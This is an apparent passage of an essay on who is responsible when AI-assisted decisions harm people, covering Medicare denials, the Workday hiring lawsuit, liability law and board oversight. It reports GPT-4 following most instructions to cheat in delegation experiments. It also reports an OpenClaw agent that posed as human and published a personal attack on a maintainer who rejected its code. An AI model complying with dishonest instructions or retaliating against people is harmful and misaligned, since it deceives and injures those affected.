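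naviHealth's 97% does not confirm the 90% in the lawsuit, though the two numbers often appear side by side. The inspector general counted refusals to admit a patient, while the lawsuit is about ending stays that had already begun. A length-of-stay prediction bears more directly on when to end a stay. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general examined. If so, the inspector general's figures reflect decisions that naviHealth's staff made without it.

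A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, makes it even harder to blame the algorithm alone. It covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where UnitedHealth denied a large share of requests even though it says naviHealth does not use nH Predict's length-of-stay predictions there. According to MedCity News (2026), UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 54% at Humana, 51% at CVS Health and 41% at the other insurers. For long-term care hospitals, the three companies denied between 71% and 80% of requests, and the other insurers denied 42%.

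These comparisons are imperfect because insurers with different members receive different requests. Still, all 19 insurers work under the same Medicare coverage rules, and their denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences in patients' needs probably don't explain all of that range. Company policy, staff training and savings goals are plausible explanations for the rest, and they can affect decisions with or without an algorithm.

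### Asking for a result without saying how

A manager who sets a 1% target never has to tell a coordinator to end a particular patient's stay. A buyer of software can likewise ask for a result and leave the means to others. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 over what the department called an algorithmic pricing scheme that harmed millions of renters. If the allegation is right, a landlord could have taken part in the scheme by asking for more revenue and accepting the recommended rents, without ever asking anyone to fix prices. No employer had to pressure him to follow the advice, because he profited from it himself.

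*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rental pricing algorithm as one of its examples of machine delegation gone wrong. It states as fact that the algorithm engaged in unlawful price-fixing, but its source is the government's announcement of a lawsuit. The paper's own evidence comes from 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, which test whether people cheat more when they can give a machine a goal instead of an instruction.

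Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. A participant rolls a die ten times and reports each result, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Since nobody else sees the die, she can earn more by lying. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine, in one of three ways, to report for them. A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment.

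| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to decide | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Which number to report | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Whether the examples were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

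Participants who wanted to cheat using rules had to write down the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die showed a two. Those who had the dial could turn it towards profit, and the machine would misreport the rolls without explicit instructions to do so. The researchers think this spares people the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, and participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

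The later experiments separated giving instructions from carrying them out. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. In the die-roll task, requests to cheat were not significantly more common for the machine than for the human. The second task involved reporting income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

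The agents' responses differed far more than their instructions did. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93% of the instructions to cheat fully at the die-roll task, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. In the tax task, the rates were 61% and 26%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance with instructions to cheat more than a general reminder about honesty did. The models tested, including GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

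### From die rolls to companies

There are some reasons to take these experiments seriously even though people played for cents. Other researchers have found that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices. The tax task is closer to a decision people really face, and it has a good record of matching real tax compliance. And because the first experiment assigned people at random, the high rate of cheating with the dial can't be due to dishonest people choosing it.

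But a die roll has a correct answer, so reporting a six for a two is plainly a lie. Whether a 91-year-old with a broken leg still needs skilled care every day is a matter of judgment, and a coordinator who refers him to a physician may sincerely think he is ready to go home. In the die-roll task, the only way to earn more was to misreport, while an insurer can also save money honestly, for example by arranging help at home so that a patient can leave when she is ready. The experiments therefore suggest that vague goals make it easier to ask for misconduct, but they can't show how much misconduct a savings goal produces in a company that has legitimate ways to meet it.

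Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social component, such as collusion. Participants also had no manager, no colleagues and no job to lose. Companies could therefore behave better or worse than the experiments suggest. In a company, someone may report a colleague who cheats, and an auditor may read the instructions. The researchers note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. But the human agents who refused to cheat gave up only a small bonus, while the plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that naviHealth's staff could lose their jobs for departing from the predictions.

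For companies, whether a person or an AI system receives an instruction may matter more than what kind of instruction it is. In the experiments, more than half of the people clearly instructed to cheat did not do so. A care coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can authorise it and miss her target, and if enough of her colleagues do the same, their managers will hear about it. If a company gave the savings goal directly to a system that also approved and ended stays, nobody would be in a position to refuse.

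## How responsibility is split between vendor, company and employee

When an AI-assisted decision harms someone, the vendor can say that the company chose to use its system, the company can say that it relied on the vendor, and both can blame the employee who approved the result. Philosophers and lawyers have several theories about what happens to responsibility in such cases, and disagree about whether any of it is lost.

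### Four accounts of what goes wrong

Suppose the bank refused the woman's loan because a credit agency had put another person's missed payment on her file. The vendor never tested for mixed-up records, the credit committee set a cut-off that made no allowance for uncertainty, and the reviewer approved the refusal in two minutes.

Everyone in the example contributed a little to the refusal, and perhaps nobody did enough wrong to deserve the blame for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and described three further barriers to accountability: people excuse errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and companies profit from owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

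With good records, an investigator could still work out what each person contributed. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, thought that for some machines even complete records would not identify anyone responsible. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and that neither the maker nor the operator can predict a machine that changes its own rules as it learns in use. A scorecard can't produce this gap, even when many people are involved. Mixed-up credit files can't either, since any lender can foresee them. His argument would fit better if the model had learned in use to penalise a harmless pattern that nobody had thought to test. A bank can reduce that risk by freezing its model after testing.

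The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned about "moral crumple zones", in which the nearest human takes the blame for something she had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The bank's reviewer would be in this position if her manager disciplined her for approving the refusal but did not ask why she had only two minutes.

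In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that absorb complaints before they reach anyone who could act on them. If the applicant phones the bank, an employee tells her, truthfully, that the system made the decision and he can't change it. Her complaint never reaches the credit committee. Even if it is clear who is to blame, the complaint has no effect on them.

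### A theorem about shares of responsibility

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that no one can divide responsibility properly once AI autonomy passes a certain level. Their theorem is about people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop, as when an agent drafts lending decisions, a reviewer corrects them, and the agent adapts to her corrections. An accountability scheme gives each person and AI agent a share of responsibility between 0 and 1 for every type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms, which the table compares with how company liability often works.

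| Axiom | What it requires | Company liability in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who causally affected the outcome have a share | An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having made one itself |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could predict the outcome | A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it could not have predicted |
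| Non-vacuity | Somebody has at least some minimum share | Usually satisfied, since the company itself is liable |
| Completeness | The shares add up to exactly 1 | Courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole loss |

The theorem measures an agent's autonomy as the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that the supervisor does not share. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in a loop with *n* members. The proof has four steps.

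1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can have shares.
2. No member can predict these outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what the AI agents do is hidden from the others.
3. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

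With three members, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can have a share of at most 0.3, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility with nobody.

The second step appears to be wrong as stated. If the loop refuses 95% of applications, a reviewer who knows this can predict a refusal with 95% confidence without understanding anything about the agent. The agent's hidden beliefs prevent her from improving on that base rate, but she can still use it. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the base rate, but the bound used in the theorem leaves it out.

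The paper also claims that an acceptable scheme always exists below the limit, but this depends on the assumption that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which may not hold for a rare outcome. If a reviewer and an agent each expect a wrongful refusal 5% of the time, their shares can add up to at most 10%, however little autonomy the agent has.

Even with a sound proof, the axioms would describe companies badly. Under the foreseeability bound, a bank that expects 5% of its decisions to be wrongful refusals can bear at most 5% of the responsibility for each one. Knowing about a risk is normally a reason to hold a company responsible, especially if it could have fixed the problem cheaply. The axioms also allow software to bear some of the responsibility. In a loop of one reviewer and one agent with Λ at 0.5, the reviewer can bear at most half, and the rest must go to the agent,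 which can't compensate anyone. If only people could bear responsibility, a loop with one person in it would fail at any level of autonomy above zero.

The bank itself is outside the loop. Its credit committee may have decided to set up the loop, but under the theorem, anyone outside the loop has no causal effect on these outcomes and therefore no responsibility for them.

None of the paper's three worked examples exceeds the limit. Λ is 0.175 in a hospital and 0.621 in a trading firm, where the limit is about 0.67, and the third example, a government office, has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this only confirms the model's internal consistency. The theorem also doesn't cover an ordinary credit application, which goes from the model to the reviewer and doesn't return.

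The paper identifies a real conflict between holding individuals responsible only for what they could foresee and making sure that someone is always responsible. Company liability often deals with this by making the organisation pay even for what no individual could have foreseen.

### Twenty conditions for unaccountability

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) also argue in *No One to Blame* that accountability is sometimes impossible "regardless of effort", but their evidence is 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They list 20 conditions that they say can make accountability impossible.

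Their list divides the problem of many hands into parts that need different solutions. Responsibility can spread among teams inside a company, or between a company and its suppliers. It can also spread among AI agents that start further agents, so the number of contributors keeps growing. A powerful vendor may set the terms for everyone who uses its system. The list also includes nominal responsibility, in which a person is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene.

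In the interviews, practitioners also described people who build or run AI systems without knowing that professional standards for their work exist, a problem not covered in the papers. A new standard would not help much if these people never heard about it.

Nguyen and colleagues applied their list to OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people can run on their own computers. One of these agents submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person who had set it up. The agent presented itself as human, so many readers saw no one else to hold responsible. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

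The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, so other systems might score lower. The score is also less informative than it looks because some questions, such as whether the system is a legal person or can learn from consequences, have the same answer for every AI system.

Despite their claim about effort, they accept that most of the conditions could change, some with better management and others with new laws. They consider only one impossible to change, which is that an AI system cannot itself be accountable. A person or company can still be accountable for the system, which one interviewee compared to suing the owner of a dog that bites you.

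### The argument that there is no gap

One objection to Matthias is that companies choose to use these systems. The bank could not predict that its model would refuse this applicant, but it knew the model was not fully predictable and used it to make money. On this view, the bank is responsible for that choice and its consequences.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology does not create a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that include assigning blame, demanding an answer from someone and getting them to change. A person who could not have foreseen a harm may still owe an explanation and have a duty to prevent it from happening again.

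This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't always identify someone to blame. A bank might test its model thoroughly and give reviewers plenty of time, and the model might still wrongly refuse an applicant in a way nobody expected. The law could hold the bank liable and make it compensate her, even though nobody there did anything wrong. Many ordinary accidents also leave nobody to blame.

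The legal scholars Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From Liability Gaps to Liability Overlaps*, accept that existing rules can leave harm without a liable party. But they argue that because developers, deployers and users work together, several of them usually have some control, even if none has full control. They propose, among other things, assuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can show that they owed no duty of care. They would also allow partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without a duty to fix it. A duty to report would suit the bank's reviewer, who might notice a suspicious pattern of refusals but cannot change the model.

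### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this idea and held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88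 in damages plus interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal could still decide the case because it only needed to compare what the chatbot had told Moffatt with the airline's policy. A customer in his position faced no responsibility gap, and he did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or which employee had approved it.

The case was unusually simple, however. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, knew which company he was dealing with, and could calculate his loss from the difference in fares. A rejected job applicant typically has no screenshot and may not know that software was involved. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

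### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023, says that employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and other applicants sued Workday rather than the employers that turned them down, alleging that its software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability.

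Workday's defence is that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control, according to its spokesperson in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. If a court fully accepted this, an employer might respond that it had only followed the software's ranking, and an applicant could end up with nobody to sue.

In 2024, US District Judge Rita Lin let job applicants argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the decision rested partly on a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. The agency argument is weaker when a vendor's software only applies criteria set by an employer than when it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

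A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further by rejecting Workday's argument that California's discrimination law did not cover applicants from other states who applied for jobs outside California. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that Lin ruled this way because Workday had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. Workday had also argued that it could not be liable where the employer was not. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers from Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, explain that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

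Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In September 2026, the applicants asked the court to let them represent everyone the tools had screened. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so the court can decide once whether the system produced unequal results.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The dispute is about three features. One compares a CV with a job advert, another scores how well an application matches the job, and a third finds past applicants who might suit a vacancy. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on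 and how to configure them.

In a separate motion, Workday asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. The judge had preliminarily approved the group in May 2025. Members must have had an application that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins the motion to break up the group, its members could still bring individual cases, Infobae reports.

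Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This supports its claim that a rejection alone doesn't show that the AI was involved, but the features could still have changed how often older applicants were rejected. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

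The case gives some support to Custers, Lahmann and Scott, because the court has so far refused to let Workday avoid the lawsuit by calling itself a vendor. It also shows that overlapping liability does little for someone who can't prove what happened to her application. Experts think such lawsuits have been rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI software, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

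### Whom people blame

The moral crumple zone is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested whether people blame humans more readily than machines. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. But when both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human.

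This partly supports Elish. People didn't automatically blame the human, but a human error made the machine's error seem less important. At the bank, a reviewer who misses the model's mistake has also made one, so people may focus on her mistake and give less weight to the model's.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or consider it legally liable. A company could therefore escape some of the blame by using an algorithm, even if the rejected applicants suffered the same harm.

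Both sets of studies asked people to judge imaginary cases. Investigators and courts have more information, as well as rules about who is liable, and they don't always hold the person closest to the error responsible. Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 began with a technician's mistake, but the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty on the firm, which had no procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

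In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was at fault, but hers was the only criminal conviction, even though Uber had designed the job that required her to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

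### Contracts move the loss

Even when the law holds a company liable, its contract with the vendor can determine who finally pays. Suppose the bank pays its vendor £200,000 a year under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. A fault in the model leads to wrongful refusals, and the bank has to pay £2 million in compensation. It can recover at most £200,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least £1.8 million itself. If the vendor had instead agreed to cover such losses without limit (an uncapped indemnity), it might have to pay the whole amount.

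The limit therefore also affects prevention, because once the vendor's expected losses exceed £200,000, it has little financial reason to spend more on avoiding them, apart from protecting its reputation. The bank has a strong reason to prevent these losses but may not be able to inspect the model. Duane Morris advises employers to review warranties, indemnities and audit rights in their contracts for AI hiring tools. Audit rights seem especially useful because an indemnity only reimburses the bank after something has gone wrong, whereas an audit might let it find and explain the fault.

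A small company may have to accept whatever terms a large vendor offers. Open-source software often comes with no promises. OpenClaw's licence, for example, disclaims liability on behalf of everyone who contributed to the software.

Contract terms like these mainly determine which company bears the loss if a claimant wins. They do not limit what the applicant can claim, because she did not sign the contract. She can sue the bank regardless of what the vendor promised it, and Workday's contracts with employers did not prevent Mobley from suing Workday.

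### What the new EU rules change about proof

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not careless. No contract term can remove its liability to the injured person.

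The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which can be very difficult with an opaque system. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

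Even after disclosure, the system may be so complex that she would find it excessively difficult to prove her case. She then only has to show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her injury. The court presumes this unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. For example, if an AI system sets the dose of an insulin pump and a patient collapses after an overdose, she might succeed by showing that a defect probably caused it, even if she can't show which part of the model produced the wrong dose. The manufacturer would then bear the risk that the system is too opaque to prove otherwise.

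But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help most people refused a loan or a job. It also makes the manufacturer liable, not the company using the product, unless that company has substantially modified it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove, including claims of discrimination in recruitment, but withdrew it in 2025.

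## What boards of directors can see and what they must answer for

When a bank has to pay compensation for a harmful model, its shareholders bear the cost and may ask whether the directors should have noticed the problem. Directors appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy and supervise the managers. In a large company, most directors are part-time outsiders who learn about its AI mainly from the papers that managers prepare for board meetings.

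### How a problem disappears on the way to the board

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a new credit model. The team that tests the model writes an 80-page report, including a paragraph on applicants who recently moved to the country and have short credit histories. The head of credit risk condenses the report to two pages for the board's risk committee. The full board gets one line on a dashboard, showing the approval rate and the default rate with a green light beside each.

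| Results for 10,000 applications | Old scorecard | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 6,000 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 240 (4.0%) | 230 (3.8%) |
| Approved among 1,000 recent arrivals | 600 (60%) | 60 (6%) |
| Approved among the 9,000 others | 5,400 (60%) | 5,940 (66%) |

The directors see only the top two rows, where the new model looks slightly better. But under the new model, the bank has almost stopped lending to recent arrivals. The total number of loans hasn't changed because the 540 loans that recent arrivals lost went to other people. If recent arrivals defaulted no more often than anyone else under the old scorecard, the bank is turning away good customers.

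Later reports probably won't reveal the problem either, since mistaken refusals don't show up as losses. The number of complaints may not change, because the bank still refuses 4,000 people in total.

A director could ask for approval rates by group, but she would have to know which groups to ask about. If each application records 20 characteristics, there are 190 ways to pair them, which is too many tables for any board to read. She could instead ask for the largest fall in approvals among any group of at least 500 applicants. That would reveal the drop from 60% to 6%, provided the bank records when applicants arrived in the country. She could ask for this figure without understanding how the model works, but she would have to suspect that an average could hide a large fall in one group.

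### When courts defer to directors

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what American directors must answer for. Under the business judgment rule, these courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that it served the company. A claimant can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise, because business decisions are uncertain and a judge who knows how one turned out could easily blame the directors for bad luck.

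In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing any written analysis of its value. Delaware responded the next year by allowing companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness alone, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

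If the bank's directors had discussed the new model, asked about the tests and approved it, the business judgment rule would probably protect them even if the model lost money. But they never made a decision about recent arrivals. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the same court said that the rule does not apply when directors have abdicated their functions or failed to act without consciously deciding not to. A shareholder would then have to rely on the duty of oversight.

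### Why oversight claims usually fail

The duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid large penalties over illegal payments to doctors. Directors can breach this duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or by having such a system and consciously ignoring its reports. Either way, the claimant must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in company law for a claimant to win on.

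Procedural rules make such a claim even harder to pursue. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to bring it must usually show that at least half of the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. She must show this with specific facts, before she can demand evidence through discovery. She can ask to inspect company documents first, but a 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits her to formal ones, such as minutes and papers given to directors.

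Some oversight claims against directors do survive a motion to dismiss. After three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream, a shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled an oversight claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

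A shareholder of the bank would have a much weaker case. The board has a risk committee and a dashboard, so it is hard to argue that it made no effort to monitor credit. She would need to show that the directors received a warning and ignored it. The testers wrote one, but it went no further than the head of credit risk. The summaries that hid the problem from the directors therefore protect them from liability.

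This gives directors an incentive to avoid detailed reports, which can later become evidence that they knew about a problem. But a report only becomes evidence against them if they do nothing about it, and a board that deliberately avoids information risks appearing to have acted in bad faith.

The oversight duty also has limited value for the people the model excluded. They can't bring the claim because they are not shareholders, and any damages would go to the bank. If the exclusion was unfair but lawful, there may be no claim at all. In the 2009 Citigroup case, a Delaware court dismissed the allegation that Citigroup's directors should have noticed its growing exposure to subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from letting the company break the law.

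### Relying on an expert that is not a person

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, so section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers advice from anyone else, if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expertise.

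An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a person with professional competence. Its output could be called a company record, but that seems a stretch when the output is a new recommendation about which company to buy. In practice, an officer will often present the output to the board as part of her own advice, and the directors can then say that they relied on her.

Suppose one director asks an AI system about a merger and spends a day checking the answer against the accounts. Another receives the same answer from the finance chief, who has not examined it, and accepts it in good faith. The statute clearly covers the second director but may not cover the first, even though she did more to check the answer. Without that defence, she would not automatically be liable, because a claimant would still have to overcome the business judgment rule and any exemption from damages.

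It is also unclear what selecting an AI system "with reasonable care" would involve. With a human adviser, a board can ask about qualifications, past work and conflicts of interest. In 2011, a Delaware court delayed a vote on the takeover of Del Monte, a food company, because the company's bank had hidden its efforts to help finance the buyer. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026), law professors at Bocconi University, expect courts to demand similar scrutiny of AI tools whose vendors have interests of their own. In one of their examples, a director secretly holds a stake in the supplier of a program that recommends acquisitions. The program could favour targets that benefit him without his having to influence any particular deal.

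### Australia asks more of directors

Australia also has a business judgment rule, but its directors are easier to hold liable.

| | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carelessness | Rarely leads to damages | Can breach the statutory duty of care |
| Who can sue | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | Also the corporate regulator, which can seek fines and bans |
| Relying on advice | Good faith, and care in choosing outside experts | Good faith, and an independent assessment of the advice |

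The leading case on reliance is *ASIC v Healey* (2011). Directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the error too. The court held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it and could not leave the task entirely to others. But the penalties were mild, and the non-executive directors paid no fine.

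The Centro directors already knew enough about the company's debts to recognise the mistake. The bank's directors have no such knowledge, because the 6% approval rate doesn't appear in their papers. An Australian court might still expect them to ask what the averages left out.

It is less clear how a director could independently assess an AI system's advice, since she could hardly repeat its calculations. She might compare the advice with other evidence, ask who tested the system and find out where it has failed, roughly as she would with an actuary's report.

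### Does judicial deference still make sense?

Montagnani and Passador think that AI undermines the reason for the business judgment rule. They argue that courts defer to directors because even bad decisions are the product of the directors' own judgment, and because directors know more about the company than judges do. If directors accept the output of an opaque system that they neither understand nor question, there may be no human judgment left to defer to, and the rule would then protect "abdication" instead of discretion.

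They would keep the rule without creating new duties. They would preserve deference where AI informs the directors' judgment but question that deference where AI replaces it. They also suggest that once AI becomes standard for analysing risk, a board that doesn't use it may breach its duty of care, so directors could be at fault for relying on AI too much or too little.

Boards, like individual reviewers, can review an AI system's recommendations in name only. Existing doctrine partly addresses this, since *Aronson* denies the business judgment rule's protection to directors who have abdicated. The harder problem is proving abdication, because the minutes of a board that spent five minutes approving a recommendation may look much like those of a board that debated it for an hour.

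Montagnani and Passador warn that paperwork required by the EU's AI Act could replace judgment, borrowing the phrase "rituals of verification" from Michael Power's work on auditing. Yet most of what they recommend also produces paperwork, such as records of deliberation, procedures for reporting strange outputs and formal board reviews. A court needs a way to tell the useful records from the ritual ones. Minutes showing that directors asked for a further test and changed the lending policy because of the result would be better evidence of judgment than a completed checklist.

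A broader objection is that directors have always relied on analysis they could not reproduce. Few directors of an insurance company could calculate its future claims, and boards routinely approve mergers based on a bank's valuation. Montagnani and Passador concede that company law never required directors to perform every task behind a decision. But they maintain that relying on an algorithm is different in kind, because it can shift the judgment itself from the board to the algorithm.

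How much relying on a credit model differs from relying on an actuary seems to depend on who can answer a director's follow-up questions. An actuary can say which assumption matters most and what would happen if it were wrong, and her reputation suffers if she misleads the board. A credit model can't answer such questions, but an employee who has tested it can, for example by changing an applicant's record and running the model again. If the board can question that employee, relying on the model looks much like relying on the actuary.

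The objection is weaker when a language model advises on the question the board itself has to decide, such as whether to buy a competitor. The model's written reasons may not be what produced its recommendation, and the directors may have no view of their own to compare the recommendation with. They could still form a view by hearing someone who has studied the deal argue against it.

### Could AI make boards more independent?

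Directors usually depend on managers to tell them how well the managers are doing. An AI system could help by reading every page of the board papers, comparing them with earlier ones and suggesting questions that managers would prefer not to answer. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group was the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and do analysis before meetings. A director at another company asks an AI system to argue against every proposed acquisition.

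Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI can challenge a director who seems to be deciding against the facts. She said a director she had known for years was now asking questions they would never have asked before. This is encouraging, but it is one person's impression, and several of the people Birchall interviewed work for companies that sell AI tools to boards.

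In the credit example, if the AI system reads only the board papers, it has the same 60% and 3.8% figures as the directors and can't discover that recent arrivals are missing, though it might request a breakdown. If it can search the loan records, it could find the problem in minutes. The board's access to information that managers have not selected would therefore matter more than the quality of the tool, and a human analyst who reported directly to the board could use the same access.

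It also matters who chooses and configures the system. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, described its AI product to a chief executive, who replied that he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with it and wanted "to make them nervous". The remark was partly a joke, but if the chief executive chose the tool and his staff supplied its information, the board would become more dependent on management, however good the tool's questions were.

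For now, McEnteggart says, boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy minutes. This adds another summary to a reporting chain that already has too many. If the two-page paper on the credit model mentions recent arrivals in its last paragraph, an AI summary might leave them out, and a director who reads only the summary would know less than before. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, worries about groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool that few of them understand.

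There is little survey evidence on how boards are handling this. Board Intelligence, which also sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. According to Birchall, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. That could mean anything from a detailed policy to one discussion, and those boards may not have settled the question. A vendor's respondents may also be more interested in AI than directors in general.

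### AI systems with a seat on the board

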